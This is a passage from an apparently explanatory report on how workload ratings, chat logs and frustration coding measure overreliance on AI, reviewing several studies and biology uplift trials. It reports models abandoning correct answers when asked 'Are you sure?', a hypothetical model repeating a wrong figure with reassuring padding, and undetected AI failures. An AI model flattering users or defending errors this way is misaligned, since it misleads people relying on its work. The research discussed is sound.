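People with full traces solved fewer problems but rated their workload about the same as everyone else. The groups were large enough that the true workload gap between the full-trace and answer-only groups is unlikely to be more than about four points. An evaluator with only the workload ratings would have had no reason to suspect that one group was doing worse.

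All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, even though an accurate estimate earned a small bonus. Within each group, these estimates had almost no relation to the number of problems people had actually solved.

The full-trace group used a different model, so its results can't establish that long reasoning traces harm people's judgement. Because GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning, the researchers used gpt-oss-20b, an open model that does. They chose problems on which the two models scored the same, but people were still reading text from a different system. The comparison between the two GPT-5 groups doesn't have this problem. There, adding a summary of the reasoning raised trust but not scores, and left workload about the same.

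The models got only five of the ten problems right, so the experiment could have measured how often people accepted wrong answers. The total scores don't separate those five problems from the rest, but they do allow a rough calculation. If the chatbot gave people the same answers as it had in testing, someone who accepted all of them would score five. The answer-only group averaged 6.18, so on average they solved at least 1.18 of the five problems the model got wrong, or 24%. For the full-trace group, the minimum is 0.46, or 9%. The true rates are higher if people also rejected some correct answers, so the full-trace group may have accepted more wrong answers, rejected more correct ones, or both.

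Fernandes and colleagues also gave people a questionnaire about how much they plan, monitor and evaluate their thinking when they work with AI. People with higher scores overestimated their results slightly more (a correlation of 0.18), so someone who sincerely describes himself as a careful checker may still overestimate how well he did.

### Wrong instructions in a headset

The most direct test of whether low effort goes with accepting errors is small. *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, describes two experiments at a laboratory in Graz. Participants followed a recipe on a juice-mixing machine while wearing augmented-reality headsets, which overlay text and markers on the wearer's surroundings. The headsets also tracked where participants looked.

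In the first experiment, 18 people had a manual in the headset and another 18 had the manual and a talking AI assistant. The assistant gave accurate instructions, so the experiment did not test whether people would accept planted errors. The assistant made little difference to workload, which was 4.5 out of 20 on the first task with the assistant and 4.7 without it. Among people with the assistant, those who trusted it more reported a lower workload (correlations between −0.59 and −0.71 on the three tasks). People may have found the work easier because they trusted the assistant enough to stop worrying, or they may have trusted it because the work had gone smoothly.

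The second experiment had 18 new participants, all of whom used the assistant. On the first of three tasks, the assistant gave wrong instructions for three of the 16 steps, while the manual stayed correct. Eleven participants followed at least one wrong instruction. On average, participants followed 1.17 of the three, so they caught about 61% of the errors.

Those 11 rated their workload on the first task at 8.5 out of 20, and the seven who followed none rated it at 8.1. The 11 didn't report less effort, as one would expect if they had followed wrong instructions to save it, and the seven who caught every error didn't report that checking had worn them out. With groups this small, though, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.4 standard deviations, so it is weak evidence that the two groups worked equally hard.

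The bigger contrast may be between the two experiments. Average workload on the first task was 8.3 in the second experiment, when the assistant made mistakes, and 4.5 in the first experiment, when it didn't. Bad advice may have made the task more tiring for everyone, including people who followed it and then had to deal with the consequences. However, the experiments tested different people months apart, and workload stayed higher in the second experiment even on the later tasks, when the assistant was accurate again.

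Trust was a better indicator than workload of who had followed the errors, with a correlation of 0.59. Rejc interprets this as trust making people more likely to follow bad advice. But people gave the main trust rating after the first task, when some had already noticed the mistakes. Before the task, the two groups' trust was similar. It then fell from 2.98 to 2.17 on a five-point scale among people who followed none of the errors, but only from 3.14 to 2.92 among the others. The difference between those drops could be due to chance, but it suggests a simpler explanation, that people who noticed the errors trusted the assistant less afterwards.

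Eye tracking showed that people with more trust in the AI looked longer at its chat window and less at the manual. But the time they spent looking at either had almost no relation to how many wrong instructions they followed. Total viewing time can't show whether someone looked at the manual when the assistant was wrong. The keystroke patterns that Liu and colleagues found are more informative here because they preserve the order of what people did.

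### Making people think first

If checking takes effort, a system that gets people to check should feel more demanding. Researchers have tried to encourage checking through *cognitive forcing*, designing the interface so that people have to think before they can accept the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, and found that it reduced overreliance but that people disliked it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question chatbots in real conversations, says that forcing "may curb overreliance at the cost of effort."

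By this logic, an evaluator who picks the design with the lowest workload could easily pick the one that encourages the most overreliance. Getting Paul to open the inspection report may mean accepting a higher workload rating.

Later work suggests that forcing people to wait for an answer is not enough to make them think harder. Fernandes and colleagues hid the answer behind a button in their full-trace group, a kind of cognitive forcing meant to make people form a tentative answer of their own first. Few participants mentioned the button afterwards. About 35% described using the chatbot as their main source of answers, and only 21% described working out their own answer and then comparing it with the chatbot's. In the summary group, which saw the answer straight away, the figures were 27.5% and 29%. If the button had made people think much harder, their workload would probably have been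 higher, but it wasn't. The change of model means this is not a clean test of the button, but the result doesn't support the idea that it helped.

The order of steps may matter more than the delay. Rejc cites a 2025 review by Gomez and colleagues describing how showing people a recommendation straight away can increase overreliance, while requiring them to make an initial judgement encourages them to evaluate the recommendation more carefully. A reasoning trace gives people something to read before the answer, but it also supplies the reasoning they would otherwise do themselves. One participant said that the chatbot "guided me step by step" and increased their confidence.

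For Ines and Paul's job, forcing might mean that the model leaves the twelve figures blank and lists the pages where they appear, so Paul would have to look them up himself. His workload would rise, and an evaluator would need a catch rate to know whether the extra work was worthwhile.

### Lower workload and learning

A lower workload may also mean that people learn less. Psychologists use the term *desirable difficulties* for obstacles that make learning harder at the time but more lasting, such as having to recall something from memory. A chatbot that removes these obstacles could make people more comfortable while they work but less capable later.

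Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Engaging With AI*, tested this with 60 people, who each wrote short answers to 12 questions, such as what threatens sea turtles. Half searched the web without AI. The other half used a chatbot and could check its answers on the web. About half an hour after the last question, everyone took a surprise memory test on what they had written about.

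Marois and colleagues expected chatbot users to report a lower workload and remember less. Workload was lower, but memory scores did not differ significantly. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Memory was related to how people searched and whether they verified what they found, so the researchers suggest that how people use a tool matters more than which tool they have.

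The experiment doesn't show whether chatbot users accepted wrong answers. They used an ordinary model with no planted mistakes, and the memory test measured what people could recall. The researchers also left the frustration ratings out of their analysis, arguing that frustration was irrelevant to the task and contributes less consistently to mental workload. That may be reasonable for a study of learning, but it removes the scale most likely to show whether the chatbot annoyed people while saving them work.

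Marois and colleagues describe earlier experiments that together make reports of lower workload very hard to interpret. In one, by Schmidhuber and colleagues, people who used a chatbot for realistic office work reported a lower load and were more productive. In another, by Stadler and colleagues, people used either ChatGPT or Google to research whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe. The ChatGPT users also reported a lower load, but the reasoning behind their recommendations was worse.

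The two tasks probably account for much of the difference. Much office work has a definite result, and how people reach it may matter little. But weighing conflicting evidence about sunscreen consists of thinking, so someone who skips the thinking hasn't done the task.

How people use the AI also matters. Marois and colleagues cite an experiment by Ju in which people read an article, summarised it and answered questions from memory. People who had an AI's help writing their summaries recalled 25% less than people who worked alone, and those who used an AI to guide their reading recalled 12% less. Both AI groups generally finished faster, so measuring only speed would have made both uses of AI look like improvements.

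### When supervising AI is hard work

AI can add work as well as remove it. In METR's 2025 trial, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time.

In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied what makes this kind of work harder by having 34 finance professionals value a company with help from GPT-4o. They estimated workload from the transcripts rather than asking for ratings, because repeated interruptions would have disrupted the long task. They divided the valuation into subtasks, mapped how financial concepts relate, and scored each message on how much of the task it touched and how well it fitted with what had come before.

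This gave separate estimates of intrinsic load, which comes from the task itself, and extraneous load, which comes from badly organised information. Both were associated with poorer work, but the association was about three times as strong for extraneous load. The strongest predictor of a decline in quality was the model switching to a different subtask without being asked. A user who asks about next year's revenue and gets an explanation of tax has to decide whether to follow it up, and then find a way back to the revenue question.

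People whose reports contained more AI-generated material did better work on average, at both high and low load. The AI material was therefore useful even in messy conversations, but it only partly offset the harm from the messiness. Less experienced professionals gained more from the AI material and also lost more from extraneous load, differences that a single average would hide.

These are estimates of how demanding the *text* looked, and Lepine and colleagues call them proxies. A long, disorganised answer might exhaust a reader who works through it but have no effect on one who ignores it. It is also unclear what caused what, since people who were already lost may have written muddled prompts, which tended to get muddled answers. The researchers matched sentences in the final report to sentences in the chat, but a match doesn't show whether the sentence was correct, so the study can't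 distinguish good use of AI material from accepted errors except through the overall quality of the work.

A high load could even be a good sign, if it comes from careful checking like Ines's and not from a badly organised answer.

The person who checks the work may also not be the person who used the AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on software written with AI, describes data from Faros AI, a company that tracks how software teams work. By May 2026, the data covered 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers still got more done with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. In an earlier survey, most developers felt AI had boosted them, while review times were already climbing steeply.

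These are a vendor's figures, and the teams were not part of an experiment, so other changes over the same period could explain some of the rise. Bugs and incidents are only an indirect sign of accepted errors, because the figures don't show which ones came from AI-written code. Still, the pattern is a serious problem for workload ratings. Suppose Paul sends his unchecked summary to Ines, who now has to verify his twelve figures as well as her own. Paul still honestly rates his effort at 30. Ines is doing the checking that would have added 20 points to his rating, but an evaluator who surveys only the people who used the AI will count those points as saved effort.

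## Finding frustration and confusion in conversations

A chat log shows how a user responded to each bad answer from the AI, which is lost when a workload rating sums up the whole task in a few numbers. An evaluator can see in the log whether a frustrated user argued, asked for a source or gave up. But people don't often tell a chatbot how they feel, so the evaluator has to infer it from what they type, using a method that someone else could repeat.

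### How people fix trouble in conversation

*Conversation analysis*, which began in sociology, studies recordings of ordinary talk in fine detail. *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974), one of its founding papers, reports that people overwhelmingly talk one at a time and work out who speaks next as they go. Each turn usually connects to the one before it, so a reply shows how the listener took the previous remark. If Ines tells Paul that the report is on his desk and he asks "Which report?", we can tell that she wasn't specific enough without guessing at his thoughts.

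*Repair* is what people do about trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. The standard account dates from 1977 and comes from Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*. They separate starting a repair from completing it, because different people may do the two. Suppose Ines gives Paul the wrong day for a meeting:

| | Ines completes the repair | Paul completes the repair |
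|---|---|---|
| Ines starts it | She says "Tuesday, I mean Thursday." | She hesitates over the day and he supplies it. |
| Paul starts it | He asks "Tuesday?" and she corrects herself. | He tells her "You mean Thursday." |

Speakers fix most of the problems in their own speech, usually before they finish the sentence. Listeners tend to hold back, and when they do step in, they mostly point to the problem and let the speaker fix it. In one of the recordings, a boy playing tag counts to ten but says "eleven" instead of "seven". Another child waits until he has finished and then questions it. The boy repeats the same wrong sequence and gets it right only when a third child asks "Eleven?"

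Schegloff and colleagues also found that people repair things that aren't mistakes and let obvious mistakes pass. The amount of repair in a conversation is therefore an unreliable measure of how many mistakes it contains.

In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) found that listeners in informal conversations across 12 languages started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. The three main ways of doing so were a vague "Huh?", a more specific question such as "Who?", and a guess that the speaker could confirm, such as "She had a boy?" People generally used the most specific kind they could, and became more specific if the first attempt failed. Specificity may also help readers of chat logs tell whether a user has located the problem. The user has if they go from "that's wrong" to "page 23 gives a different number", but probably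 hasn't if they type "try again" three times.

### What changes when one speaker is an AI

A chat log leaves out much of what makes repair easy to spot in speech. *Mm, Wat?* (2025), which tries to detect requests for repair automatically, uses the rhythm and pitch of people's voices as well as their words, but a typed chat has only the words. People also fix their own sentences before they press send, so the most common kind of repair is missing from the log unless software records their typing, as in the study that found hesitation in mouse and keyboard logs.

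People also seem less inclined to start a repair with a machine. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes an experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people talked with a conversational agent through a text interface or a person who spoke the agent's words. They started repair less often through text, and even less often when they knew the words came from a machine. Typing may also partly explain why repairs go unfinished. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that users of the discussion site often start repairs that nobody completes.

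The AI's side of the repair is also unreliable. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tested five language models on about 5,100 maths problems, half of which had no answer. The best model identified only 45% of the unanswerable ones. A simulated user then questioned every answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?"

GPT-4o kept more than 70% of its wrong answers. A version of DeepSeek-R1 corrected more than 60% of its wrong answers to the solvable problems, but when asked "Are you sure?", it kept only 57% of its correct answers to those problems. Today's models are much better at maths and may respond differently to being questioned. Still, a changed answer after a complaint doesn't prove that the user caught an error, because the first answer may have been right.

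Length also matters because trouble in speech usually concerns the last thing someone said, whereas a chatbot's answer can run to two pages and contain several mistakes. A user may object to the tone of the first paragraph but accept a wrong figure in the sixth.

### Why sentiment scores are not enough

*Sentiment scoring* uses software to rate how positive or negative a text is. It is quick and inexpensive, but a poor guide to whether someone is relying on the AI sensibly. If Ines types "Page 23 gives 11", the software would probably rate the message as neutral, though she has just caught an error. If Paul types "Perfect, thanks!" in reply to a draft with the wrong figure, his message gets a high score.

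Frustration is also narrower than negative sentiment or dissatisfaction, since someone can be dissatisfied with an answer but calm about it. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (2024), a study of frustration with automated customer dialogue systems, notes that it is difficult to convert satisfaction levels into frustration.

Averaging sentiment over a conversation mainly loses the order of events. An angry message followed by a correction means something different from the same message followed by "whatever, use it", but the average score doesn't distinguish them. In conversation analysis, the evaluator reads each message as a response to the one before. This takes far longer, so an evaluator with thousands of logs could use sentiment scores to choose which ones to read, as long as the sample also includes cheerful conversations.

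### Seven codes for what users do

A coding scheme lets two people do this close reading in the same way. Coders give one of the seven codes below to each user message that responds to an AI answer, and use an eighth label for anything else, such as a new request.

| Code | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased request | The user asks for the same thing again without identifying a fault | "Give me the main findings, but properly" |
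| Correction | The user supplies what they think is the right answer | "It's 11, not 17" |
| Challenge | The user doubts the answer but offers no replacement | "That can't be right" |
| Request for explanation | The user asks for a reason, a source or a clearer account | "Where did you get that?" |
| Expressed confusion | The user reports not understanding or not knowing what to do | "I'm lost, what is a fillet weld?" |
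| Resignation | The user drops a doubt that nobody has resolved | "Fine, leave it" |
| Unexamined acceptance | The user adopts the answer and neither the chat nor the log contains any sign of checking | "Great, now make it shorter" |

Some messages fit two codes. For example, "That can't be right, page 23 gives 11" is both a challenge and a correction. Coders need a rule for these cases, such as choosing the more specific code. They should also rate frustration separately, perhaps as none, mild or strong, since a person can make a correction calmly or furiously.

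Unexamined acceptance is the hardest code to apply. Ines might check a figure against a paper copy of the inspection report before accepting it in the chat. Without a record of what she did outside the chat, "no visible checking" would be a more accurate label.

None of the codes shows whether the user or the AI was right, because a user can "correct" an answer that was already correct. The evaluator therefore still needs a record of the AI's errors.

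### Two equally frustrated users

Suppose the inspectors examined 17 welds and found cracks in 11, but the model's draft lists 17 cracked welds. Ines and Paul both find this suspicious.

Ines asks, "Seventeen seems high, are you sure?" (challenge). The model repeats the figure. She types, "This is so annoying. Which page is that from?" (request for explanation), and the model refers her to page 23. She opens the page, finds the error and types, "No, 17 is how many they examined. 11 had cracks" (correction). Her summary has the right figure.

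Paul starts with the same question (challenge) and gets the same reply. He types, "This is so annoying. Just give me the right number" (rephrased request). The model gives 17 again and adds a paragraph about how thorough the inspection was. Paul replies, "Fine, leave it" (resignation), and hands in the wrong figure.

Ines and Paul each complained once, in the same words. Coders would probably rate them as equally frustrated, and the two users might also give the same answer on the NASA-TLX frustration scale. But after the model repeated its mistake, Ines asked for something she could check outside the conversation, while Paul asked the model to check itself.

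Paul noticed the problem, so his case is not unexamined acceptance. To help him, an evaluator would have to make it easier to act on a doubt, for example by adding page links to the draft.

### Checking that coders agree

Two coders should work through the same messages separately, without knowing which AI system the person used or whether the finished work was correct. A coder who knows that Paul's figure was wrong can easily read resignation into a harmless "fine".

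The simplest measure of their agreement is the percentage of messages they code alike. But two people who use a code rarely will agree on most messages by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 200 messages is a challenge. Both say yes to 20 messages and no to 160. They disagree on the remaining 20, with each coder saying yes to 10 of them.

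- Observed agreement is 180 ÷ 200 = 0.90.
- Each coder answers yes for 30 messages, or 15%. By chance, both would answer yes 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 of the time and no 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 of the time, which adds up to 0.745.
- Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) = 0.61.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By common rules of thumb, 0.61 is moderate to substantial agreement, but the coders agreed on only half of the 40 messages that at least one of them marked as a challenge.

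Kappa can be much lower when a code is rare. If the coders again disagree on 20 messages, but this time about resignation, which they both see in only two messages, observed agreement is still 90% but kappa falls to 0.11. Dingemanse and colleagues had this problem in their own coding. They normally required a score of at least 0.66 on a similar statistic, but accepted 75% plain agreement where an uneven split between categories had lowered the statistic.

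That exception would be risky for resignation. If one coder never used the code and another used it for 12 of the 200 messages, they would still agree on 94% of them. For a rare but important code, it is better to report how many messages at least one coder marked and how many both did (here, 22 and two). The coders can then discuss their disagreements, tighten the definition and try again on messages they haven't seen.

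### Using language models as coders

Researchers increasingly use language models to label conversations when there are too many for people to read. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* with 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai website, using a tool that let them see grouped results but not individual chats.

Their validation was thin. For each feature they wanted to code, they labelled ten conversations by hand and compared the results with the model's labels. The model was right 56% of the time at first, and they rewrote its instructions until it got everything right. But they retested it on the same ten conversations, so the perfect score is weak evidence that it would label others correctly. Even on new conversations, a model with a true accuracy of 75% would get all ten right about once in 18 attempts. The researchers also checked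 that the labels varied across a larger sample, but that doesn't show the labels were correct.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to look for failures in conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. When both models read the transcripts, they agreed 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. Three models then tagged each transcript with signals, such as the user expressing frustration. When the first two models were given only a summary of these tags, kappa rose to 0.84.

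The coders may have agreed more only because they were reading the same summary, and they would have agreed just as much if it had been wrong. Also, if a chatbot makes a mistake that the coding model would make too, the coding model will probably record the conversation as successful. Potts and Sudhof were partly protected from this because their coders were far more capable than the chatbots in the transcripts, but they acknowledge that monitoring the newest models would be harder.

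Good agreement between people doesn't guarantee accurate automatic coding either. Lachenmaier and colleagues had two people judge whether a model had mentioned what was wrong with an unanswerable question. The two judges agreed well (kappa = 0.786), but a simple program trained on their labels was right only 75% of the time.

An evaluator should therefore have people code a random sample of conversations that weren't used to write the model's instructions, then compare their coding with the model's, separately for each code and each group in the trial. Suppose users of two AI systems challenge an answer in 50 of each group's 100 conversations, but the model finds 80% of the challenges in one group and 60% in the other. It will count 40 challenges in the first group and 30 in the second, even though the true numbers are equal.

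### When users type nothing

An evaluator who counted complaints would miss most failures, because many users don't react to a bad answer. Potts and Sudhof examined 100,000 conversations and judged that 63% contained some kind of failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% were clearly visible failures, and the rest were mixed.

Many failures left no visible sign partly because 63% of the conversations had only one user message. In longer conversations, the share of failures with no visible sign fell to 50%. The researchers also had newer models answer 2,000 of the same prompts. The failure rate dropped from about 42% to under 10%, and most of those failures still left no visible sign. But each test had only one user message, written before the newer model answered, so the tests don't measure how often people would object to a newer model's mistakes.

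Silence is best treated as missing data. Someone who stops typing may be satisfied, may have given up, or may have gone to check the source. Suppose an AI makes a known error in each of 100 conversations. In 30 the user corrects it, in 20 the user explicitly accepts it, and in 50 the user types nothing more. Leaving out the silent users gives a catch rate of 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. The finished work would show whether the user caught the error in most of the silent cases, and a short question at the end ("Why did you stop?") might explain some of the others.

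### What frustrates software engineers

*Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (Martinez Montes and Khojah, 2025) surveyed 62 software engineers from companies and universities about how they felt when a language model let them down. Just over half of the emotions they described were frustration or feelings that could turn into it, such as annoyance.

Wrong answers were a leading cause of frustration, particularly when the model repeated them after the engineer had corrected it. Other causes were misunderstood requests, tasks the model couldn't do, and answers in a style the person disliked. Two engineers were irritated by a model that apologised every time they corrected it. Their complaints were about the apologies, so an evaluator would be wrong to count those complaints as a sign of factual errors.

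More than a quarter of the emotions were closer to sadness, including disappointment and guilt. Some of these engineers blamed themselves for writing a bad prompt. An engineer who does this might send a polite, reworded request, which a sentiment score would miss.

When asked what they usually did after an unexpected answer, 41 of the 62 respondents said they changed the prompt, 12 gave the model feedback and two did nothing. Others switched to another model, searched the web or solved the problem themselves, and in all three cases the chat log would show no further messages. For 48 of the 62, the model's failures didn't affect their motivation to finish the task, so someone who is frustrated with the tool isn't necessarily about to abandon the work.

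The respondents were recalling their own behaviour, and nearly all of them already knew language models well. The survey didn't measure whether the frustrated engineers caught more mistakes.

### Detecting difficulty from skin and mouse movements

People who are struggling often don't ask for help. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, cite earlier research in which fewer than 10% of people answering surveys used optional explanations. They built a system that tries to detect difficulty from mouse movements and skin conductance, which changes with arousal. When it predicts that someone needs help with a question, it offers an explanation from a language model.

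They tested it on 32 people answering general knowledge questions, such as how a turbocharger works. The system adjusted to each person during the session, and they compared it with versions that adjusted in the wrong direction or at random. With the properly adjusted system, the share of correct answers rose from 41% to 62%, and the share of occasions when people needed help but the system missed it fell from 50.9% to 22.9%.

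This is good evidence that behaviour and physiology can reveal difficulty that people don't mention. It is less useful for judging reliance, because the experiment tested the timing of help, not whether people would reject bad help. Paul's skin might react as strongly as Ines's when the model repeats the wrong figure. The signal would show that something had bothered them both, but not that only one of them then opened the inspection report.

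The method could still make coding more efficient. An evaluator could look up the moments when the sensors registered difficulty and read what the person typed next. If the person typed nothing, that would be more suspicious than if they had typed nothing after a routine answer.

### When confusion helps

Confusion can help people learn, so it isn't always a sign that an AI is failing its user. Researchers who study learning distinguish confusion that people resolve from confusion that persists. Someone who works out why two things don't fit together can understand them better than if they had been given a smooth explanation. If they stay stuck, they tend to become frustrated and then stop trying.

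A count of confused messages is of little use on its own because it doesn't show whether the confusion was resolved. Suppose a novice types "I don't get why this step comes first" and, after two more questions, correctly explains the reason in their own words. Another types the same thing, receives a long answer and moves on with "ok". Both have one message coded as confusion, but only the first has shown any sign of resolving it. Coders could mark each episode as resolved, unresolved or unclear, and count it as resolved only if the person does something that depends on understanding, rather than just replying "ok" or "thanks".

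One engineer in Martinez Montes and Khojah's survey of 62 people said they were more motivated after the model failed, because "I usually understand the problem a lot more". A single response illustrates the idea but doesn't show that it happens often.

Shao and colleagues make a similar distinction for *friction*, their term for anything in a conversation that slows the user down. They found friction in 49.7% of conversations and called it productive when it led to clarification, refinement or learning. Friction was both common and often productive in topics such as debugging software and developing a brand. But they judged learning from the conversations alone, without testing anyone, so some users who appeared to learn something may not have.

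### Do people who push back catch more errors?

Few studies link frustration or repair in AI conversations to known errors. The closest evidence comes from large collections of chats in which a language model judged the outcomes.

In the conversations that Shao and colleagues analysed, users who met friction took active steps to deal with it 78.7% of the time. The outcome was productive in 81.5% of cases when users challenged the model's reasoning, and in 76.8% when they corrected a factual error. Rewording a request did less well, with an unproductive outcome in 19.8% of cases.

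These figures fit the contrast between Ines and Paul, but they don't establish that challenging an AI helps people catch errors. People are more likely to challenge an answer when they know the subject, and that knowledge, rather than the challenge, may explain why things went well. Users may also reword requests when the model can't do what they want. And if a user wrongly challenges a correct answer and the model changes it, a coder without an answer key could easily record the result as productive.

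*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) compared skilled and unskilled users in about 21,000 conversations. The most skilled users had failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled, partly because the most skilled users attempted harder tasks. But 59% of their failures were clearly visible in the chat, compared with 12% for the least skilled. The most skilled users were also more likely to recover at least partly.

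The measures of skill and visible failure partly overlap. A language model rated users' skill from the same conversations, counting behaviour such as refining an answer over several messages as skill and passive acceptance as a lack of it. People who react to problems will therefore tend to be rated as skilled, and their failures will tend to be visible. The low failure rate among the least skilled users may also be an underestimate, since a failure is harder to detect when the user doesn't object. Potts and Sudhof found that skill still predicted visible failures after they accounted for conversation length and task difficulty, but those controls don't remove the overlap.

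Participants who pushed back on errors that researchers had planted could still accept them. In the earlier experiment with doctored survival rankings, one participant argued with the chatbot but ended up convinced by its wrong answer.

An evaluator who plants errors could test the codes by comparing how often people catch an error after challenging the AI, asking for an explanation or rephrasing their request. The comparison should account for how much each person knew beforehand. Experts might both challenge the AI more and catch more errors, which would make challenges look effective even if training novices to type "Are you sure?" did little good.

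## Workload and frustration in biology uplift trials

Safety researchers worry that a language model could help a novice do dangerous biology, so some run trials to measure how much it helps. Three of these trials also recorded how the work felt or how people behaved. Active Site, a research nonprofit, collected NASA-TLX workload ratings over eight weeks. The data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio used language models to label the feelings in participants' writing. Researchers at Los Alamos watched ten novices at a laboratory bench.

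None of the teams planted errors in the AI's output, so their data can't show whether people who found the work easier caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. The data can still show whether ratings changed along with uplift.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the three trials. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They were randomly assigned to have access to either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people), which were far behind today's models. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and the scientists who judged the results didn't know which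 group a sample came from.

Three of the tasks formed the core workflow: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. The main outcome was the share of people who succeeded at all three.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
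| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |

Only nine people completed the core workflow, four with AI and five without. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants can change a result based on so few completions. The researchers had chosen the trial's size by assuming success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without.

Cell culture provides the best evidence of uplift. The gap in success rates between people with and without AI narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.059) on a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, with 80% of AI users succeeding compared with 62% of the others (*p* = 0.025). AI users also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

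AI users also tended to get further with the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group got that far. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who get stuck at one step also miss the later ones. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

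### Frustration fell in both groups

Participants filled in the NASA-TLX every day for each task they had worked on. The researchers averaged each person's ratings over the week and then averaged across the group. They report these figures for the first and last weeks:

| | With AI, week 1 | With AI, week 8 | Internet only, week 1 | Internet only, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
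| Physical demand | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Temporal demand | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Performance | 5.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Effort | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Frustration | 5.1 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

The table doesn't give the range of the scales, but the numbers look like ratings out of ten.

Frustration started at the same level in both groups and fell by 1.0 with AI and 0.6 without, so most of the fall had nothing to do with AI. People may have got used to the laboratory. Even if the most frustrated participants left, that can't explain much of the fall. Although 25 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, frustration fell almost as far among those who stayed, from 5.0 to 4.2 with AI and from 5.0 to 4.5 without.

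On average, AI users got somewhat further and reported slightly less frustration, if frustration differed at all. These averages give no sign that AI raised frustration by helping novices reach harder obstacles.

### Too few people to call the ratings similar

Hong and colleagues describe frustration, effort and performance as similar in the two groups throughout the study, but the trial was too small to establish that for frustration.

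The gap in week 8 was 0.4 points, and people's ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.1, so the gap was 0.4 ÷ 2.1 = 0.19 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many people:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The ratings table doesn't show how many people filled in the week 8 form. A reasonable guess is 64 per group, since that many attended nearly all the sessions.

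- With 64 people per group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of √(15.7 ÷ 64) = 0.5 standard deviations, or about one point on the scale.
- To reliably detect a difference of 0.19 standard deviations, it would have needed about 430 people per group.

If AI lowered frustration by 0.4 points, a trial of this size would show a significant difference only about one time in five. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.1 points less frustration with AI to 0.3 points more. A reduction of 1.1 points would be a bigger difference than eight weeks of practice made.

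Showing that two groups are similar takes a different test. The researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then show that the whole interval fell within that limit. If the limit were half a point in either direction and there were no true difference, they would need about 300 people per group.

Adjusting people's week-8 ratings for their week-1 ratings would make better use of the existing data by removing some of the variation between people. If the two ratings correlate at 0.5, this would reduce the 430 to about 320. The daily ratings from the six weeks in between would also help.

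### Which way does the performance scale run?

The groups clearly differed only on the performance scale. In week 1, the average was 5.8 with AI and 5.0 without, a gap of about half a standard deviation. If everyone rated their work that week, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand trials. Even allowing for twelve comparisons (six scales in two weeks), it is inaccurate to call these performance ratings "similar".

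The gap could mean that the AI users felt either less successful or more successful than the others, depending on which way the performance scale ran. On NASA's original form, a high performance rating means that people think they did badly, but some researchers reverse the scale. Hong and colleagues don't say which version they used, and Taylor lists the lack of a standard scale design among the criticisms of the NASA-TLX, so readers can't assume it was the original.

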